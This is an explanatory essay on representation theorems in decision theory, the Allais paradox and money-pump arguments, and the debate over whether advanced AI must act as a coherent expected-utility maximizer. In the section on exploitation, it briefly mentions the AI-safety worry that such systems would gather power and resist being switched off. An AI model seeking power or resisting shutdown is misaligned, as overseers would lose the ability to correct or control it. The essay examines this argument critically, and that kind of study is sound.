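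- Continuity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then for some p it is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when it ranks pA + (1 − p)C at least as high as pB + (1 − p)C.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome x a number u(x) such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its u(x). The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that a function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proofs of existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

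The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with lotteries over the best and worst outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. The continuity axiom implies that the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and some lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

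The traveller now faces a lottery with a 1/2 chance of Bangkok and a 1/2 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller will like this lottery just as much if we replace Bangkok with the lottery that matches it. The new lottery gives a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and 3/8 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. Every lottery, over any number of outcomes, reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. Independence also ensures that the traveller prefers a larger chance of Cardiff to a smaller one, so a 40% chance of Cardiff beats the original lottery. Conversely, anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms.

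The proof uses a structural assumption that many lists of the axioms omit. The traveller must be indifferent between a lottery whose prize is another lottery and a single lottery with the same final chances. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, much as a temperature keeps its place between freezing and boiling whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Because the scale is arbitrary, we cannot tell from the numbers whether one person wants Cardiff more than another does, which matters for John Harsanyi's later use of the theorem to defend utilitarianism. We also cannot tell why the traveller chose as they did. A traveller who finds Bangkok only a little better than Amsterdam but hates gambling might also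 give Bangkok 3/4 on the original scale.

Critics have attacked every axiom. Completeness requires the agent to compare even very different goods, and many philosophers deny that rationality demands this. Defenders of transitivity reply to its critics that an agent who violates it is open to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. Continuity implies that if you prefer $10 to nothing and nothing to death, some small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people reject this, though they would risk crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill. The most famous objection is to independence, and it also applies to Savage's version of the theory.

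### Savage: beliefs from preferences

The probabilities in a lottery are given, but a mountaineer isn't given the probability that the weather will turn. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Savage's theory starts with states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For instance, walking without an umbrella leads to a miserable, wet walk if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't.

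The derivation relies on the idea that people would rather stake a prize on the likelier of two events. To put a number on your belief that it will rain, we could compare a bet on rain with bets on ten coin tosses, which have 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails. Suppose you don't mind which sequence you bet on. If you would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 of them than on rain, your probability of rain is about 0.3. More tosses would make the figure more exact.

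If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's six axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of u(f(s)) × P(s) over all states s, where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. The first axiom requires complete and transitive preferences over acts. The second, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of the independence axiom. It requires the agent to ignore any state in which the two acts being compared have the same outcome. The third requires that how the agent ranks outcomes does not depend on the state, and the fourth that which event it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. The fifth requires only that the agent is not indifferent between all acts. The sixth requires that the states can be divided so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one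 part never reverses a strict preference.

This result requires strong structural assumptions. The agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. An example is an act that results in a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains, which nobody could perform. Describing the outcomes in more detail makes the problem worse. If you like lemonade better on hot days, how you rank "drinking lemonade" depends on the state, which violates the third axiom. You can fix this by changing the outcome to "drinking lemonade in hot weather", but then you need a preference about an act that gives you lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have since found a version that needs only two constant acts,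 which reduces the problem.

The sure-thing principle is plausible only if the agent's choice does not affect how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to eighty" as a state, because smoking makes it less likely. The states would have to be something like the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. But to choose suitable states, we need to know which events the smoker believes are independent of the choice, and we were supposed to use the theorem to infer the smoker's beliefs.

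Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids both problems by letting probabilities depend on the act and by leaving impossible combinations out of the agent's preferences, but those preferences no longer determine a single probability function. One of its axioms requires, roughly, that if two equally desirable propositions pass one test of being equally likely, they pass every such test. Jeffrey wrote frankly, "The axiom is there because we need it," and added that the plausibility of the result justified it. By the standards for begging the question, this axiom gives a doubter no new reason to accept the theory, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it can be defended independently.

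An agent can satisfy every axiom and still have foolish beliefs. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012), in *Rationality of belief*, add that people often have too little information to form the probabilities the theory requires. They conclude that satisfying the axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief.

### The Allais choices

In the early 1950s Maurice Allais proposed two choices that many people make in a way that violates the independence axiom. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

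| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 2 to Gamble 1, because they would rather not risk a certain $2,400 for an extra $100. But they prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, because they will probably win nothing either way, and the larger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance of winning.

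No utility function fits both preferences. If Gamble 2 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 1, then

u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u($2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500).

If Gamble 3 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 4, then

0.67u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) > 0.66u($0) + 0.34u($2,400),

and subtracting 0.66u($0) leaves the opposite inequality:

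0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500) > 0.34u($2,400).

When Savage first considered a version with much larger prizes, he chose as most people do. He then wrote the gambles out as tickets. In each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever gamble you choose, so your choice matters only if one of the first 34 is drawn. On those 34 tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage decided that his first reaction had been a mistake and corrected it.

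This supports independence as a recommendation, since a thoughtful person saw the violation and found a reason to change their preferences. But Allais could look at the same table and keep his. The argument assumes that we should judge a gamble ticket by ticket. Someone who likes Gamble 2 because it is certain likes a feature of the whole row, which can't be seen when a column is covered.

Lara Buchak's 2013 theory allows for this attitude. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the total is expected utility. A cautious agent has an r(p) below p for chances between 0 and 1. Suppose that r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and that utility equals dollars. Gamble 1 offers a 99% chance of at least $2,400 and a 33% chance of $100 more, so its value is r(0.99)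 × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100, or about 2,386, which is less than the certain 2,400 of Gamble 2. Gamble 3 is worth r(0.33) × 2,500, about 549, and Gamble 4 is worth r(0.34) × 2,400, about 547. The agent therefore has the common preferences, even though $0 has the same utility in every gamble.

Buchak also proves a representation theorem, using essentially Savage's axioms but with a weaker principle in place of the sure-thing principle. As with the two bargaining solutions, the proofs cannot show which axiom is better. Bottomley and Williamson proposed a rival alternative in 2024, in which an agent's attitude to risk can vary with how much is at stake.

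### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can also deny that people who choose as Allais predicted have violated anything. If you turn down a certain $2,400 and then draw ticket 1, you win nothing and you also regret your choice. Suppose we call this outcome "$0 with regret" and give it its own utility. The common preferences then require only that

0.01u($0 with regret) < 0.34u($2,400) − 0.33u($2,500) < 0.01u($0),

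which is possible if regret makes winning nothing worse. How much worse depends on the other utilities. If they equal dollars, the middle term is 816 − 825 = −9, so "$0 with regret" must be worse than losing $900. That seems a lot of regret over $2,400, though some people may feel it.

Sometimes a redescription is obviously right. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses another of Amartya Sen's examples of a polite guest, from 1993. A friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, you politely take the small one. These choices form a cycle if the options are just pieces of fruit, but they make sense once we distinguish taking the big apple from taking the big apple and leaving your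 friend the small one. At least when we describe the options only as fruit, the case counts against menu-independence, the requirement that how you rank an option not depend on what else is on offer.

But once we allow outcomes to be redescribed, it is hard to know where to stop. John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" are different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. Redescription can remove any circle in this way, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of preferences.

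In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applies this point to AI, objecting that any behaviour maximizes the expected value of some utility function. He was responding to the argument that a highly capable system must maximize expected utility, since otherwise it would choose strategies that are worse by its own standards, and that it will therefore pursue goals in a way that could endanger people. Even a robot that only twitches on the floor maximizes expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to a complete history of the world if, at every point, the robot does exactly what this robot would do given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other history. The robot's twitching guarantees it a utility of 1, the highest possible.

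The argument is correct, and it shows how much depends on what counts as an outcome, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave open. The axioms still exclude some preferences over lotteries between whole histories, but nobody sees a robot choose between two such lotteries, so its behaviour can't reveal a violation. Concluding that AI systems will pursue goals therefore requires a further premise, such as that a system cares about money or the later state of the world and not about its exact sequence of movements. The theorem gives no reason to believe this premise, though the way developers train a system may give a good one.

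Broome proposed two ways to limit redescription. The first is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational. Under either rule, transitivity again rules out some patterns of preference. But each rule requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Broome concluded that nobody can hold that rationality demands only consistency.

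James Dreier replied that we need only ask what Maurice cares about. If Maurice minds declining a mountain in favour of the sofa, the distinction is legitimate, whether or not we think it sensible. If Maurice had just not noticed that the preferences were circular, they are irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, if such a choice were possible. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences for a different reason: going to Rome makes Mauricette homesick when staying at home was an option. Mauricette may well prefer mountaineering to "home instead of Rome", and so fail the test for no good reason. Mamou concludes that decision theory presupposes a description of what matters to the agent and needs a separate theory to supply it. Philip Pettit thought that everyday psychology would have to supply it.

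Dreier's test may be too narrow, but the idea behind it seems right to me insofar as it separates what the agent cares about from whether its preferences fit together. In practice, that means settling the list of outcomes before looking at the agent's choices.

### Whether the utilities are in the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers Shah by considering what the agent itself wants. An assistant program might buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade it to one with morning classes for $7, and then accept a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you first had for $5. If the program in fact wants you to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change, and so do its makers, even if an observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximizes. Grace thinks that such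 corrections will usually make a system more goal-directed, but does not know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still make the Allais choices.

This reply works only if an agent has preferences and beliefs that are separate from its behaviour. The usual argument for maximizing expected utility depends on a similar assumption. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the argument as starting from the premise that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, so some utility function represents them. The argument then adds the premise that this function is the agent's true utility function, and concludes that a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem does not establish the second premise.

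Meacham and Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the probabilities and utilities a representation theorem assigns to an agent may not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. Suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he believes and wants. The same problem arises when we use the axioms as advice. Jones, who wants above all to drink a glass of fine whisky, can pour it down the sink without violating any axiom, provided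 that Jones's choices match those of some imaginary puritan.

The axioms do not show that people's degrees of belief should be probabilities, even if we add David Christensen's rule that people should prefer to stake a prize on whichever event they think more likely. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that we can replace each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that belief runs from 1 to 10. An agent who multiplies each utility by (b − 1)/9 and adds up the results will rank every act exactly as an expected utility maximizer does. Yet b does not obey the laws of probability. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, but the certainty that one of them will come up gets 10.

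Meacham and Weisberg give an example that is harder than b to dismiss as p in different units. They replace p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 into 0, 2 and 8. This preserves the order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps. Holding that both scales describe the same state of mind requires a rather coarse view of what a degree of belief is. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's point to work out when two representations differ only in wording, and finds that some representations that imply the same preferences still describe different psychologies.

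Savage's defenders can appeal to inference to the best explanation. If someone's choices fit expected utility perfectly, the simplest explanation may be that the person has the beliefs and desires the theory attributes to them, as the encyclopedia's notes suggest. Holmes's injury is a possible alternative explanation, but far-fetched. This argument seems reasonable for an agent that satisfies the axioms, but the Allais choices are evidence that most people do not.

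Alternatively, one can give up the claim about the mind and conclude only that a rational agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg are too harsh in saying that this makes the theorem pointless because the conclusion merely restates the axioms. The conclusion is equivalent to the axioms, but a traveller who accepts them and has placed Bangkok at 3/4 can use it to work out how to rank every lottery over the three cities, which is hard to see from the axioms alone. Requiring people to have utilities in this sense is not trivial either, since anyone whose preferences violate the axioms has none.

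Many economists read the theory in this as-if way, while philosophers tend to treat utilities as real mental states. Okasha (2016) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the philosophers' reading is better for describing people, but that giving advice requires the economists' reading. Thoma (2021) goes further in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* and recommends the economists' reading even to those who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. On Thoma's view, preferences are patterns of choice, from which we can infer the attitudes behind the choices. But on the as-if reading alone, the twitching robot counts as a utility maximizer just as a chess program does. To tell them apart, we need either a limit on what counts as an outcome or evidence about how each works.

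## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to satisfy the axioms

Representation theorems give no reason to expect that any agent will satisfy the axioms. Many writers on AI safety have thought that money pumps provide such a reason, at least for highly capable AI. The same writers often expect a system that maximizes expected utility to gather power and resist being switched off, so if the money pump argument works, they have a reason to expect highly capable AI to do both.

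### The coherence argument

Steve Omohundro seems to have started it in 2007, with a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Its best-known statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), reconstructs the argument in order to attack it:

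1. There are theorems which state that, unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If someone else gains what the agent loses by following a dominated strategy, they have exploited the agent, or money-pumped it.

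Yudkowsky's conclusion is more guarded than the third line. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and the essay offers expected utility only as the default guess about how an advanced machine would look to us. If the machine's mistakes are too subtle for people to notice, we will predict its behavior best by treating it as coherent.

### Trading in circles

Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice, but pay a penny to get pineapple instead. Then they accept a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. They end up with the mushroom slice they would have had without trading, and a penny less.

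This pump in Yudkowsky's essay catches only people who take each offer as it comes. Someone who knew the whole series in advance would see that accepting onion leads back to mushroom, and would stop at pineapple. But a different series catches people who look ahead:

| Step | Offer | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion now for a penny, or go on | Pays for onion, since going on would lead to pineapple |
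| 2 | Pineapple, or go on | Would take pineapple, since going on would lead to mushroom |
| 3 | Onion or mushroom, both free | Would take mushroom |

The person pays a penny for an onion slice they could have had for free by choosing onion over mushroom at step 3, but that choice would have gone against their own preference. So someone with circular preferences has to either lose the penny or be ready to act against one of those preferences.

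Yudkowsky applies the same idea to rates of exchange. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and an orange. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she values an orange.

Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, is a more serious case. He cares only about how many lives the money saves. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but turns down $10,000 of hygiene training that would save a hundred people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such move is possible, and each option is small compared with the budget, we can describe him as paying for every life that costs less than some figure, perhaps $500,000, and for none that costs more. He need not have any figure in mind. If he cares about children and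 old people separately, his spending fits some rate of exchange between them, unless he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

These examples are good arguments against circular preferences and wasteful trades, but they don't prove the first premise. Yudkowsky says so in a footnote, calling them "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### What the cited theorems assume

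Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite for the first premise and found that none of them states it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Whether an agent that violates the axioms loses anything |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions are probabilities on some scale | Anything about preferences or losses |
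| Dutch book theorems | Someone can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its beliefs violate the laws of probability, or when it updates them by any rule but the standard one | Whether its preferences satisfy the axioms |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Whether preferences are complete and transitive, which it assumes |

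The last two do mention losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept, and lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

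The same method yields the rule for conditional probability. Suppose a person will buy or sell any of three tickets at these prices:

- 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.
- 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it doesn't rain.
- 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the match is cancelled.

The last price should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents. An opponent sells the person ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten of the third. The opponent makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

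Both examples concern beliefs and assume that the person puts a definite value on every bet. Yudkowsky admits that no sensible bookmaker buys and sells at the same price, and treats the story as shorthand for a longer one that assumes only that the person prefers more apples to fewer.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument for expected utility. Suppose an agent has to choose what to take on a walk, and these are its utilities:

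| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 2 |
| Raincoat | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |

Neither of the other rows beats the raincoat in both columns. But an agent that tossed a fair coin between taking the umbrella and taking nothing would average 4 in the rain and 6 in the dry, so the raincoat is dominated. It is also the only policy that no probability of rain can justify, because the umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above a half, taking nothing is best if it is below, and those two tie for best at exactly a half. By the theorem, a policy is dominated if and only if no probability can justify it.

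To fill in the table, though, we had to give the agent a single number for every result. If the agent could not compare staying dry with having its hands free, we could not assign these numbers or start the proof.

Critics replied that Thornley's title was a quibble. One commenter compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's assumptions might not hold. This complaint about the title seems fair, since many theorems bear on coherence. But it doesn't support the first premise, which is a claim about what particular theorems state.

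In response, Yudkowsky tried to fill the gap with one money pump to establish transitivity, another to establish completeness, and the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. This would be a reasonable repair if both pumps worked. In the pump for completeness, whenever the agent could not compare two goods, the exploiter would swap them in whichever direction suited the exploiter, since an agent with no preference would not object.

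### Why a gap is not a tie

Robert Aumann and others have denied that rationality requires completeness, according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009). The paper reports that people have often defended the axiom by saying that everyone chooses in the end. Since an agent who favours neither of two options must still do something, it can seem obvious that the agent is indifferent and that completeness needs no money-pump argument. But the paper adds that Savage already worried about how to tell indifference from a failure to compare.

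Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when we add a dollar to the egg. The agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. It may still pick one, but its choice doesn't show that it considers them equally good.

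Agents with gaps do seem open to exploitation. Let A be the egg, A− the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the others. In a pump Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent first chooses between keeping A and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between B and A−. It has no preference for A over B, so it may move on, and no preference for B over A−, so it may then take A−. It has then lost a dollar without ever choosing something it liked less than the alternative in front of it.

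But the agent's preferences don't force the loss. It could have kept A or taken B. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After turning down A, the agent would then choose B over A−. It has no preference between those two, so the policy doesn't require it to act against its preferences.

The same holds for any agent that knows in advance what it will be offered, can work out what it would do at each later step, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent passes up an option X only if something not worse than X lies ahead. The policy could make it choose Z over a better option Y only if Y were worse than X. Z would then be worse than X too, because it is worse than Y. Everything ahead would therefore have been worse than X, and the agent would not have passed X up.

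A commenter found a case that the policy handles badly. An agent turns down X for a gamble that it reasonably prefers, and the agent loses the gamble. Someone then offers it a slightly worse version of X. The policy forbids the agent from taking the offer, even though it is much better than what the agent now has. Thornley accepted the point and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since turning X down.

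Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into theorems. Under Petersen's rule, the agent takes the plans still open to it, discards those its preferences rule out, and then discards any that was worse at an earlier point than another of the remaining plans. It may follow any plan that is left. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, so long as no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. Under these conditions, an agent that knows what lies ahead never settles on a plan that is worse than another available plan. The same holds with chance events if their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. That last restriction is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from the end and breaks ties in a suitable way.

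The assumption most open to doubt is that the agent knows which trades it will be offered. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. An agent that foresaw this would take A at once. But if A costs a penny at the start, the foresighted agent will pay it, whereas without the later offers it might have taken C for free, so it is paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, though no other strategy dominates it, and also came to doubt that we can assume advance knowledge of trades when predicting what advanced AI will do. Complete preferences do not protect an agent against surprises either, since it may pass up A expecting something better and find only worse options left.

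### Whether the past should count

The fullest defence of money-pump arguments is Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book, which offers one for each of the four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so much of the defence depends on his argument for completeness.

Gustafsson tries to show that an agent with a gap must end up worse off. The argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up. Under this principle, taking A− over B cannot be irrational, because A is no longer available. But passing up A and then taking A− is irrational as a whole, and Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the irrational choice must be passing up A. The agent is therefore required to keep A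 whenever the alternative is a later choice between B and A−. Gustafsson then builds a longer series in which the agent's preferences and this requirement together compel every step, and the agent still ends up worse off.

The requirement is odd if an agent's preferences can have gaps, so that it cannot compare some options. Suppose an agent cannot compare apples with bananas. Under the requirement, the agent must take a banana now because it might otherwise end up with a slightly worse one, even though it could avoid that by taking an apple instead. A commenter on Thornley's post suggests that the requirement appeals to us because we slip into treating the gap as a tie, which any small risk of getting the worse banana would break.

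Separability is attractive because dwelling on an option that has gone looks like the mistake of honouring sunk costs. But Yudkowsky's money pump for the independence axiom shows how much the principle assumes. Suppose an agent has preferences like those in the Allais choices. It prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays for the prize selected by a switch, which is initially set to the $1 million. Before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of the $1 million or, if it changes the switch, a 45% chance of the $5 million, so it pays a penny to change it. The coin lands in the agent's favour. The $1 million would now be certain, so the agent pays another penny to change the switch back.

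The agent loses the second penny only because it reconsiders after the toss. In 1990 Edward McClennen proposed "resolute choice", in which an agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A resolute agent pays at most one penny. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* questions whether anyone can do this. After the toss, the agent prefers the certain million and has to act against that preference to follow its earlier plan.

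The difficulty is much smaller for Thornley's policy, because an agent with a gap in its preferences never has to act against its current preferences to follow the policy. Separability therefore supports completeness less strongly than it supports independence. Even for independence, it is unlikely to persuade people who keep their Allais preferences, since anyone who judges a gamble as a whole has a reason to consider what can no longer happen.

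Gustafsson concludes that rational agents must have complete preferences. But using the coherence argument to predict how an AI will behave requires a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore options they have passed up. Any system that remembers its past choices and uses Thornley's policy would make that premise false.

### Whether the policy fills the gaps

A more troubling objection is that the policy may avoid exploitation by making the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley grants that the agent would have to act that way once it had made a wide enough variety of choices, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

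John Wentworth has argued both sides. His 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function. The committee trades only when it strictly prefers what is on offer, so it avoids Chang's pump. But suppose the agent holds A, and can trade it for B and then trade B for an improved version of A. The committee doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it refuses the first trade and misses the improvement. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences do play dominated strategies. The committee model suggests that the members might avoid this by striking deals with each other.

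Suppose one member of the agent cares only about apples and the other only about oranges, and they have one of each. A coin toss will decide whether they are offered 3 oranges for their apple or 3 apples for their orange. If they considered each offer separately, the member who stood to lose a fruit would veto it. But if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, they will have either 4 oranges or 4 apples, which averages 2 of each instead of 1, so both members should agree to the deal. Anyone watching the agent afterwards would think it traded apples and oranges at a fixed rate.

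Petersen denies that this completes the agent's preferences. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference for hay and might go to the water tomorrow. In comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this merely moves the completion to the start. If the agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, it makes little practical difference that it could have picked another. Petersen answered that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference, so inferring one would lead us to predict the agent's future choices wrongly.

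Petersen and Wentworth are partly talking about different things. Petersen is right about what the agent prefers, but the coherence argument is supposed to predict behaviour, and Wentworth's point matters more for that. In Robert's hospital, an administrator who plans the whole budget without waste will follow some rate of exchange between children and old people, even without a view on how to weigh them against each other. Avoiding waste does not settle which rate, or whether next year's budget will follow the same one if nobody plans the two budgets together. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested describing such an agent as rolling a die to choose a utility function at the start of each game and then playing by it. This is much weaker than having one utility function throughout, though it may be enough to support some of the worries about AI.

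Petersen also proves a limit on how far completion can go when an agent keeps discovering new options. Suppose the options fall into groups, and two options are comparable only if they are in the same group, in which case they always are. Then at least one option from each group stays open to arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent faces. The result assumes that comparability is transitive, so it doesn't cover many ordinary gaps. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make it preferable to the album, but adding a million dollars probably would. The egg is then comparable to the egg with a million dollars, which is comparable to the album, yet the egg and the album are not comparable to each other.

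The fruit deal also has a hidden premise. This agent prefers neither 4 apples nor 4 oranges to one of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses an axiom requiring that, if an agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. An agent that accepts this axiom has no reason to want the deal, whose appeal comes entirely from averaging. The paper proves that the axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, and presents this as a reason to look for a theory without independence. So someone who gives up completeness may have to either give up independence too or accept some pressure to fill the gaps in their preferences.

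### From an incentive to a prediction

Even a perfect money pump would show only that an agent could lose something. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's work, points out that even if agents that violate the expected utility theorem are exploitable, it does not follow that an AI will be driven to conform. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough for the problem to be worth its attention, respond by changing its preferences instead of accepting the loss, and be able to change them.

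Grace, who also wrote that page, thinks that competition with more coherent agents pushes a system further towards coherence, but expects the changes to be small. A system that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less and so pursue whatever it wants more effectively, much as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns undoing each other's policies. This is plausible for systems that already have something like preferences, but it concerns inconsistent rates of exchange. A system that plans around a gap in its preferences wastes nothing, so competition puts little pressure on it to fill the gap.

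*Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (Bales 2023) examines the whole argument and concludes that it fails, but that seeing how it fails helps us work out how to model advanced AI. That seems like the right approach. An AI could still turn out to maximize expected utility because of how people train it, or because maximizers are simpler to build than agents that keep track of what they have turned down. Those are engineering claims that we would need evidence about real systems to support.

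### Tests on language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some evidence of this kind. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 short descriptions. They asked each question in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average score and a spread. In the largest language models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also answered more decisively, and their scores for lotteries came closer to the expected scores of the prizes.

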